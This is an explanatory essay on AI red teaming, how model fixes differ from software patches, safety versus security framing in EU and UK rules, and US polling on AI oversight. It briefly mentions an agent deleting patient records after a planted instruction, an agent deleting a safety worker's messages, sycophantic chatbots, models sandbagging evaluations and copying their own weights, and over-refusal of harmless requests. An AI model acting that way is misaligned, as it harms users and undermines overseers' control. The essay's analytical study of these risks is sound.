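Security engineers also have a procedure for dealing with what a red team finds. Suppose a hospital's website lets patients read their test results, but the programmers forgot to make it check whose results a patient is asking for, so anyone with an account can read a stranger's. An outside researcher notices this and privately tells the company that makes the software. A programmer adds the missing check in a few lines of code, and the company sends it to its customers as a *patch*. The researcher repeats the request, and it now fails. Every hospital that installs the patch gets the same protection.

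The procedure works when the flaw is in a definite place, everyone agrees it is a flaw, the program's owner can repair it without changing much else, and a simple test shows whether the repair worked. Real software often falls short of this because owners ignore reports, patches break other functions, or faults go unnoticed for years. But engineers can at least say what a finished repair would look like.

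### The same steps with a trained model

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, and no particular line of code produces a bad answer. The security engineer Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that ordinary software behaves mostly as programmers expect because they write its rules. Developers train a model towards the behaviour they want, but they can't reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, even one very similar to its training examples. Many models also give different answers to the same input, so a model can pass every test and still fail later.

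People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red teaming by the risk they examined. Of these, 69 dealt only with outputs that people may reasonably disagree about, such as violent images or hate speech, and 19 dealt only with outputs that nobody would accept, such as leaked private data. Fixing disputed outputs can make models too cautious. Feffer and colleagues cite research that found models refusing to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

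Some researchers told OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers about weaknesses in their models, but according to Feffer and colleagues most of those weaknesses persisted. In a rare exception, researchers who had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI then changed ChatGPT to make the method succeed less often, and changed its terms of use to forbid attempts. Telling one company may not be enough, because an input that exploits a weakness in one model often works on others with a similar function.

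OpenAI made the failure rarer without ruling it out, and developers can seldom do better. They can train the model further to refuse certain requests, or add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. Suppose such a fix reduces a failure from one answer in 100 to one in 10,000. An ordinary user becomes a hundred times less likely to run into it. But a determined person can ask 10,000 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 percent. The hospital's repaired website, by contrast, would refuse all 10,000 requests.

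Further training also changes weights that the model uses for other things. Rescorla's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. An attempt to make Grok less "woke" ended with the chatbot calling itself "MechaHitler".

If a model fails only occasionally, repeating the reported request once after a patch is little evidence that the patch worked. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, since 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. Even that result covers only requests like the ones in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

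A hospital wants to install the patch for its website, but when a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep the old version, and someone who wants help with fraud has a good reason to. Rescorla adds that users can undo the training that makes a published model refuse requests, with little loss of ability, and that a company can't withdraw a model once it has released the weights.

The comparison with software works much better for the ordinary programs around a model. An AI agent acts through tools, such as a command that deletes files, and engineers can patch those in the usual way. The hospital whose agent erased 11,000 patient records could take away the agent's permission to delete and then confirm it was gone. Rescorla says the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. This helps whether the agent obeyed an intruder's hidden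 instruction or made its own mistake, but not when the answer itself is harmful, such as false medical advice.

British officials accepted part of this difference when they justified the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on the ground that "AI has distinct differences to software". The differences they listed still mainly concern attacks, such as corrupting training data.

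### What the security vocabulary brings

The vocabulary made AI testing a profession with job titles, methods and employers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes work by a standing team at Microsoft. Outside testers gained a recognised role too. In a survey of experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, cited by Feffer and colleagues, 98 percent of respondents agreed that labs working towards human-level AI should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

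Security researchers had also spent decades working out how to publish a dangerous flaw without helping criminals, and AI policy could borrow their methods. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for AI companies, commits signatories not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. Signatories may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless publication would, for example, make a serious risk materially worse. The code also mentions bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find and report problems. A ministry can commission a test with a team, a deadline and a written report far more easily than it can commission "safety", so officials gained something they could order and pay for, as American and British government testing of models later showed.

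### What it tends to hide

A red team that imagines an enemy may miss harm that involves no enemy. Rescorla lists chatbots that flattered users excessively, encouraged them to hurt themselves, or reinforced their delusions over long conversations, although neither the user nor the company wanted this. In another case, an AI agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety. Rescorla keeps the usual distinction between accidents and attacks but traces both to the same unpredictability. The distinction also blurs when a model refuses a harmless request and the user, with no bad intention, rewords it until the model complies, as an attacker would.

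*Harm to groups* is hard to see in a single answer. If a hiring model ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, each ranking may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of them. Such a comparison is more like an audit than a break-in, though *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside companies, finds that the boundary between the two is increasingly blurred. Testers may also lack the knowledge to recognise such harm. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most testing is in English and that most employees who red-team have limited expertise in language, culture, history, law or ethics.

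A *wrong goal* fits the security vocabulary worst, because the model may be doing exactly what its training rewarded. If a tester finds a symptom, such as a lie about a finished task, the developer trains the model not to lie in that situation, but the goal that led to the lie may survive. The European code gives a related example of a limitation that companies should report, which is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to detect. Unlike a website with a missing check, a model may also hide the problem from testers. Under the code, companies should guard against models that deceive their evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test.

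It is uncertain how much of this neglect comes from the security vocabulary, since nobody seems to have compared similar teams with and without it. Time and money explain some of it. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd workers with 30 to 50 minutes per task kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get, and left harder risks untested. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that red teams concentrate on risks that are easy to measure, that regulations mention, or that have caused a public controversy. These pressures would also affect a team with a more neutral name.

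### Security theater

The best-known criticism is that red teaming mainly reassures people. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Testers shared specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases, and no organisation published the full cost. Developers often didn't say how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked. Feffer and colleagues warn that, with so little information, red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", and that using it as the answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater".

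Feffer and colleagues point out that employees who test their own company's AI may never recommend blocking a release, because the company wants to sell the product, while outside testers may recommend it but can't enforce it. Software companies face the same conflict, but a buyer can at least check whether a particular bug still exists.

Feffer and colleagues found the six cases through public reports and news stories. A company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to announce it, so the cases don't show that red teaming never stops a release. They also found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to relying on red teaming alone, and to a definition of it too vague to use in regulation. Companies with red-teaming experience also asked NIST, the US standards agency, for more concrete guidance.

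Later critics have mostly called for broader testing. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testers concentrate on the model and overlook the product, the users and the company's decisions. They want red teams to work at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the hospital, such a team would have asked before installation whether an agent needed to delete files at all. Their complaint is partly that AI developers have borrowed too little from security, where red teams examine whole organisations and someone tracks each finding until it is fixed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says red teaming still "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation" and recommends large tests open to the public, though it notes that few organisations have tried them.

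Microsoft's testers accept "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current red-teaming efforts. They respond by attacking complete products as a real opponent would, and by describing threats with a shared scheme that covers both safety and security. This approach addresses the complaint about testing models in isolation, but it does not settle who can stop a release, because the testers still work for the company whose products they test.

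*Security methods, safety goals* (Leal, 2025), a practitioner's column, describes a test in which Leal's team set up 24 leading models as business chatbots with identical safeguards and attacked them. Every model failed at least sometimes, but the attacks' success rate ranged from a few percent to well over 60 percent. Such large differences suggest that the tests measure something a buyer would want to know, which counts against the charge that they are pure theater. But Leal earns a living from automated testing, and the column doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

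Leal proposes treating red teaming as a security method with a safety goal. The team would imagine attackers and use their tools, but would judge its success by how much harm, such as fraud or dangerous advice, it prevented rather than by how many weaknesses it closed. Leal argues that calling the work only "security" tends to send it to a department that measures data breaches, while calling it only "safety" tends to produce documents that look good and chatbots that fail against the first competent attacker. Both claims are plausible, but the column gives no examples of companies where a label had either effect.

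### Safety duty or security duty

The EU AI Act treats adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models as a way of assessing risk to the public, although the method came from computer security. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce that risk. A separate paragraph requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

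The Commission's code of practice, with which companies can show that they comply, keeps safety and security measures apart in the same way:

| Activity | Where the code puts it |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming the model | Model evaluation |
| Making the model's refusals hard to get round | Safety measures |
| Red-teaming the company's network and buildings | Security measures |
| Patching the company's software | Security measures |
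| Stopping anyone, including the model, from copying unreleased weights | Security measures |

The drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of the common "threat modelling" because, as the glossary explains, the second term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. For the model's own behaviour, they ask how likely a safeguard is to become less effective, which suits a statistical fix better than a patch. Model evaluations must also cover loss of control, one of four risks that every signatory has to assess. Yet a model that copies its own weights to another computer is listed under security as an "insider threat", alongside disgruntled employees and spies.

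The classification matters because the code exempts some companies from its security measures but not from model evaluation. The exemption applies if a company's model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief could download the more capable model instead. If the drafters had classed all red teaming as security, these companies could have skipped testing whether their models manipulate people or resist correction.

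*The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by the security company HackerOne, lists "frequent red teaming" as a requirement and offers the company's tests of AI models in response, but the code uses the phrase for checks on networks and physical access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as guidance on how developers should both test and secure their models. A UK government paper on frontier AI included red teaming among nine processes for companies' *safety* policies.

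The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to choose staff, to be both robust and secure, and it separates the two by cause. One paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while another covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model fail (the European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full wording). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July, and these duties now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

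If the hospital's agent counted as high-risk, the paragraph that applied to its maker would depend on how the false sentence got into the invoice, even though the agent would have read the same words and deleted the same records either way. The paragraph on attacks would apply if an outsider had planted the sentence, and the paragraph on errors would apply if a supplier's clerk had typed it by mistake.

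## What polls and experiments show about the public

Advocates of AI rules need wording that voters will accept, and they often cite polls to show that theirs is popular. Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI rules, and researchers have run a few randomised experiments on how descriptions of AI change opinion. Few of these studies directly compare safety language with security language.

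### Three questions about testing AI models

One poll from June 2026 resembles a direct comparison of the two framings. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports how 1,007 likely US voters answered eight differently worded questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across the questions. In five of them, respondents chose between two approaches, such as required and voluntary review. In the other three, they supported or opposed a single proposal. Respondents favoured mandatory safety testing before release by 71 percent to 13, a formal review process by 65 to 19, and national-security testing by 59 to 23.

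Anyone who saw only those labels might conclude that "safety" beats "national security" by 12 points. The full questions, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), make that hard to defend:

| | Mandatory testing | Formal review | National-security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Congress, through a bill | The White House, through an executive order | The federal government, already working with companies |
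| Who runs the tests | The companies | Not stated | Government experts |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | Not stated | No requirement mentioned |
| Dangers named | Large-scale harm, weapons, adversaries | "Serious risks" | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks |
| Support and opposition | 71% to 13% | 65% to 19% | 59% to 23% |
| Support among Democrats and Republicans | 72% and 72% | 64% and 66% | 56% and 65% |

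The word "safety" appears in all three questions. The last part of the national-security question is whether people support "government safety testing". The mandatory-testing question, which did best, includes the security arguments that tests would keep bad actors from turning AI into a weapon and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

The proposals also differ in substance. Under the national-security proposal, government experts test models in cooperation with companies, with no stated requirement that companies take part. When the institute asked separately about review, 65 percent said it should be required and 22 percent said it should be voluntary. Some people may therefore have rejected national-security testing because they thought it too weak. Others may have objected to government influence over private companies, which was the critics' argument in that question.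 The percentages don't show how much these reasons mattered compared with a dislike of security language.

Question order may have mattered too. In the published list, the national-security question is the first about AI, and the mandatory-testing question comes after twenty others, several of which mention bioweapons or loss of human control. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had read much more about the dangers of AI before they reached the testing question.

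The AI Policy Institute presents its findings as a case for legislation, although it describes its work as independent research. In *New Polling* (2026), its announcement of an earlier poll, it wrote that voters "want lawmakers to act". A chart in the June report is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it omits government-led safety standards, which only 61 percent of Republicans preferred to company-led ones. When the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, however, the results were similar.

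The same poll shows a much larger effect that has nothing to do with safety or security. The institute offered a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's in two questions. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, compared with 21 percent when the alternative was a set of mandatory safeguards. The ban was essentially the same in both questions, so the 42-point drop came from the alternative. Someone who wants moderate rules would choose a ban over no regulation and safeguards over a ban. A percentage from a forced choice is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the other option.

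### A security question from another pollster

A May 2026 poll of Republican voters comes closer to testing the word "security". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) asked 750 of them how the government should oversee advanced AI. The law should require "independent security testing", according to 71 percent, while 17 percent preferred voluntary tests by companies. A month later, 72 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported the bill for mandatory "safety tests". The similar results suggest the label makes little difference to Republicans, but the polls used different question formats and separate samples.

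The AI Policy Institute's question, a choice between required and voluntary review, is a better match in format. In it, 62 percent of Republicans wanted a required "government safety review", 9 points below the figure for security testing. The word "security" in ARI's wording could explain the gap, but so could the word "independent". *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a Gallup survey, found that 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests, 48 percent wanted the government to, and 37 percent wanted each company to. People who distrust the government could easily prefer ARI's wording for that reason alone.

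Some poll questions combine "safety" and "security," so they can't be used to compare the two. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Someone worried only about stolen medical records and someone worried only about AI escaping human control could both have given that answer.

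Poll results can also vary less with small changes in wording than with who asks the question. After the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in some AI development, YouGov asked Americans about the idea in several wordings. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, support ranged from 58 to 61 percent. Rethink Priorities then asked a question that mentioned the letter but said "some" technology leaders had signed it, instead of "more than 1000". It estimated support at 51 percent. The wording may have caused part of that drop, but the two organisations also used different samples and methods.

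### Democrats and Republicans

Many people expect security language to appeal especially to Republicans, and some of the AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that it does. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI (72 percent to 61), national-security testing (65 to 56) and cybersecurity requirements for AI companies (71 to 65). Democrats were more likely to support government-led safety standards (67 to 61) and working with other countries on shared standards (55 to 49).

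Most of these gaps are small for a poll of this size. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points, whereas a simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of about 3.1. The difference comes largely from weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the electorate. With the larger margin, the 1,007 respondents provide about as much information as 540 randomly chosen people. Each party makes up roughly a third of the sample, so chance alone would produce a gap between the parties of about 10 points or more one time in twenty. Of the gaps above, only the one on export controls is larger than that.

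Other answers in the same poll, however, show that Democrats did not generally reject arguments about national security. One question mentioned officials' fears of "serious national security risks" and offered a choice between helping American companies develop AI quickly and reviewing advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Among Democrats, 74 percent chose review, as did 62 percent of Republicans. On another question, 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans put keeping AI from America's enemies ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate.

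Party loyalty may explain part of the difference over testing. The question described something the federal government was already doing under President Donald Trump. In the same sample, 81 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats approved of his performance. A Democrat could favour testing AI for bioweapons and still hesitate to let his administration do it.

ARI offered its Republican respondents two quotations from members of Trump's team. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had said that the private sector should be allowed to "cook", and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the government would make sure things "stay safe". Respondents preferred Bessent's view by 71 percent to 12. The result shows that Republicans don't object to the word "safe" when a Republican official uses it. It doesn't show that the word won them over, because Sacks's slang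 may have put people off and Bessent may be more popular.

The parties differ on international competition. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. But they were close on losing control of AI, a concern of the safety framing, with 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreeing that Congress should make sure the risk is addressed.

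### Agreeing with a warning and acting on it

Overall, 84 percent agreed with the statement about losing control, 7 percent disagreed, and the rest were unsure. An "off switch" for the most powerful systems had 86 percent support. These are the highest figures in the poll, and campaigners who warn of catastrophe could reasonably cite them as evidence that the public agrees with them.

A message test from the previous autumn seems to show the opposite. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In each of 15 rounds, participants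 saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

The method, called *maximum difference scaling*, makes people choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. If a message appears 3,500 times and people pick it as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, its score is (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or +0.20. A message that people pick equally often as most and least compelling scores zero. Because people pick one of each on every screen, the scores across all the messages must balance out around zero.

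Trippenbach and colleagues' test ranked themes against each other, so one had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. The test had no control group that read nothing, so it can't show whether the extinction messages made people more or less willing to sign a petition, and it didn't offer a real petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job risks to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This weakens the claim that the winning theme would mobilise people.

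According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme closest to national-security language was weapons of mass destruction, which drew modest interest overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. That fits the idea that security language appeals along partisan lines, but the weapons messages described mass death as well as enemies, and they did worse than messages about children.

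Both results can be true because they measure different things. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that AI carries a serious risk of loss of control and that Congress should deal with it. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, and unlike the questions about testing, the statement came without a critic's argument about cost or slower innovation. People also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages. Someone can sincerely want Congress to prevent a loss of control and still find a message about their child's chatbot more compelling.

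Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found the same difference in a single survey. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue. The title's "don't care" is a little unfair, since a person may rank the cost of living above a catastrophe that seems distant or beyond their influence. But legislators seeking re-election will pay more attention to the few voters who rank AI as a top issue than to the larger group who think extinction is likely.

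Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak appeal of messages about extinction. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The third explanation fits the results best, because job loss and troubled children are familiar. The researchers did not test any of the three directly, for instance by asking people how frightened or personally affected each message made them feel. They also note that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. But people can search for a term to understand a news story without wanting a new law.

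They want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, and they argue that messages about everyday harms will do this better than messages about extinction. An advocate who mainly fears extinction might object that a campaign about jobs and children would lead to laws on jobs and children but leave the most dangerous systems unregulated. The message test provides no evidence on this, because it measured how compelling people found the messages, not which laws they wanted afterwards.

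### What experiments have changed

Several experiments on AI have used random assignment or measured views before and after reading. One of them, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. About a quarter of participants read that some people say AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another group read a one-sentence "Pandora's box" warning that some say AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

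Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. The control group averaged 2.50, the hopeful group 2.59 and the Pandora's box group 2.41. The difference between the two message groups was statistically significant, at 0.17 standard deviations, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more supportive than one from the Pandora's box group about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages made no difference.

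Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they had some effect in combination with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the Pandora's box message and saw images of the killer robots from *The Terminator* and an Avengers film. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful message and saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. A newspaper warning illustrated with a Terminator may therefore affect readers slightly more than the warning alone.

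Longer texts had larger effects. In a May 2024 experiment with 3,165 Americans, some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, and others read one of similar length on its risks. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group again read only a definition. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

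The risk article made readers' views of AI's likely effects more negative by 0.80 points and reduced support for developing AI by 0.67, but it increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21. Support for regulation may already have been too high to rise much. The benefit article improved views of AI's effects by 0.40 and support for development by 0.24, and it didn't reduce support for regulation.

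These estimates may be somewhat too high. The researchers removed readers who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the article groups may have contained more patient people. The risk article also combined many harms, from surveillance to students who never learn to write, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

The most extreme material comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers mainly studied anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI with nuclear weapons. The group had 97 people after the researchers excluded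 those who did badly on a reading test.

Those 97 viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably after reading, and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of evidence with a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well the data fit the hypotheses of a change and of no change. The factor in favour of a change was about 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for confidence in testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the packet's warnings.

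The finding on society is more reliable than the one on testing. Participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, but they answered different questions about testing, always in the same order. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers also compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, and people who have just read three alarming articles may guess which answers the researchers expect and give them.

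In the main part of the experiment, which is more relevant to labels, the other 718 participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about chatbots or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films. Half of the packets used anthropomorphic language and half presented the same content in plainer language. For example, some participants read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read a version that referred to the mechanisms behind them. When the researchers pooled both technologies, 12 of 13 measures of opinion favoured the conclusion that the wording made little or no difference, and the remaining one was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording had no overall effect on people's judgements of AI products.

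The content of the texts therefore changed opinion, but their wording mostly did not. This suggests that swapping "safety" for "security" in an otherwise identical text would not change many minds. But "security" may have a larger effect than a phrase such as "the models think", because it can suggest enemies, soldiers and secrecy even when the text mentions none of them. Hou and colleagues also tested only one reading session, and they acknowledge that repeated exposure over months could have an effect.

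The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes larger tests of wording, from surveys conducted between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute, a think tank that advises non-profits on communication, tested 32 short messages on 7,867 adults in three waves, and compared the people who read each message with a control group that read none. Agreement that biased AI causes harm was 6.5 percent higher than in the control group among people who read that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people, and about 1.75 percent higher among those who read a version that mentioned only society's biases. Most of the other effects the institute reports are between 2 and 7 percent.

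All of FrameWorks' messages were about bias, so the results can't show whether a safety or a security framing works better. The institute tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, so some will pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck. Even if none of the messages had any effect, one or two of the 32 would still be expected to pass on any single outcome. The institute's graphs show the results behind its recommendations, which makes the typical effect look larger than it probably was.

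Critics of catastrophe language often worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi that tested this. People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that such talk does not distract individual readers. As the review points out, the experiment does not show whether it diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which survey respondents do not control.

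### The race with China

The best-known national-security argument against strict AI rules is that they would let China win. Polls suggest that many Americans care about this competition. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a 0-to-10 scale, and 37 percent gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House's account of a race.

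When polls ask people to choose between regulating AI and staying ahead of China, however, most tend to choose regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than other voters. Change Research, which conducted the poll, had also found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with its own interest in restricting AI.

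Change Research asked respondents to weigh American leadership against something they would have to give up, while RAND did not. Similarly, people can agree that Congress should prevent a loss of control without choosing that warning over one about jobs. The difference between the polls also weakens the conclusion that the public and the White House agree, because the dispute in Washington is about what to give up for the lead. The poll questions don't show how people would answer after hearing a president argue that losing the lead would endanger the country, which is how they encounter the argument in practice.

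National-security arguments don't always favour faster AI development. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds of voters prioritised keeping powerful AI away from adversaries over faster innovation, while 21 percent preferred faster innovation. Fear of China can thus lead people to favour restrictions on selling chips as well as fewer restrictions on building models. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country experiment with hypothetical policies, found that people preferred international rules to national ones, and that this preference was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

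*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, describes a randomised experiment that tested the race message on four groups. One group read a short news article in which a senior National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Two other groups read that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and the other with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. The control group read no article.

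The article about staying ahead of China had little effect. Musk's warning led to a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI, but the warning in Hawking's words had no comparable effect. If people were responding to the risk of war, both warnings should have worked. Musk's fame, the wording or chance could each explain the difference, and repeating the experiment would help to tell them apart.

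The experiment also underestimates the effect of race language. Before the articles, all four groups, including the control group, read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, so the nationalist article could add only a little to that message. A better control group would have read a text about AI that didn't mention China. The results also predate ChatGPT and several years of speeches about the race, which may have made people more receptive to the argument or tired of it.

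### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have changed only the label, giving one group a text about AI "safety" and another the same text about AI "security". Such a test would be simple to write. Half the respondents could read that Congress is considering a bill to require independent *safety* testing of the most powerful AI models before release, and the other half the same sentence with *security* in place of *safety*. The tester, legal requirement, list of dangers and opposing argument would be the same in both versions.

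A second experiment could measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the danger. Each of four groups would read about testing an AI model, called either "safety" or "security" testing and meant to prevent either foreign theft of the model or its escape from its operators' control. If support depended on the danger and hardly at all on the name, campaigners could stop arguing about which name to use with the public. If "security" won more support only when the text mentioned foreign theft, the label would be useful for some dangers and useless or harmful for others.

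The main practical obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that 60 percent support "safety" testing and that the pollster wants to be able to detect whether "security" raises this to 65 percent. By the usual conventions, the test should give a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time when there is no difference, and should detect a real 5-point difference 80 percent of the time. The number of people needed in each group is

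n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] / 0.05²

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two conventions, the term in square brackets is the random variation in the two groups' answers, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The result is about 1,470, so the pollster needs roughly 1,500 people per group, or 3,000 in all. Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take roughly four times as many people.

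Those figures assume simple random samples. If weighting reduced the information in the sample as much as it did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, each group would need about 2,700 people. If the institute had split its 1,007 respondents in half and changed one word of the question for one half, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 12 points or more. Such a poll could show "no significant difference" even if the wording had an effect large enough to decide a close vote.

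Testing the claim that security language wins over Republicans in particular takes an even larger sample, because the pollster must compare the word's effect in one party with its effect in the other. Even if all respondents were split evenly between the two parties, reliably detecting a 5-point difference between the effects would take about four times as many people as the simple test, or around 12,000 before allowing for weighting.

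## How officials, scientists and newspapers describe the danger

Researchers can study the words that officials, scientists and journalists choose themselves, whereas polls use the pollster's wording. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, scientific organisations, individual experts, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together.

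Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells started from securitization theory, which explains how an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival. The theory fitted only some of the texts, because other writers treated AI as a security matter without naming an enemy or asking for emergency powers. The researchers therefore distinguished *threat language* from *risk language*. Writers using threat language name an adversary, insist on urgency and justify exceptional measures such as secrecy. Those using risk language describe harm that could come from many directions and call for prevention through monitoring, safety margins and ordinary regulation.

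In the invented hospital case, the health minister who asked for the power to shut down models by decree was using threat language. A minister using risk language would say that agents with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, and would propose inspections. Two of the 25 texts fitted neither description. One was Secretary of State Antony Blinken's September 2024 remarks on AI and development, in which he named no enemy and nothing in need of protection. The researchers classed the remarks as ordinary politics, in which a government weighs one good against another.

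Both risk language and threat language can occur within either the safety framing or the security framing. The word "security" was the most frequent code in the study, with 1,367 uses, and it appeared with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times. Readers can therefore infer little about which measures an official wants from the official's use of the word "security".

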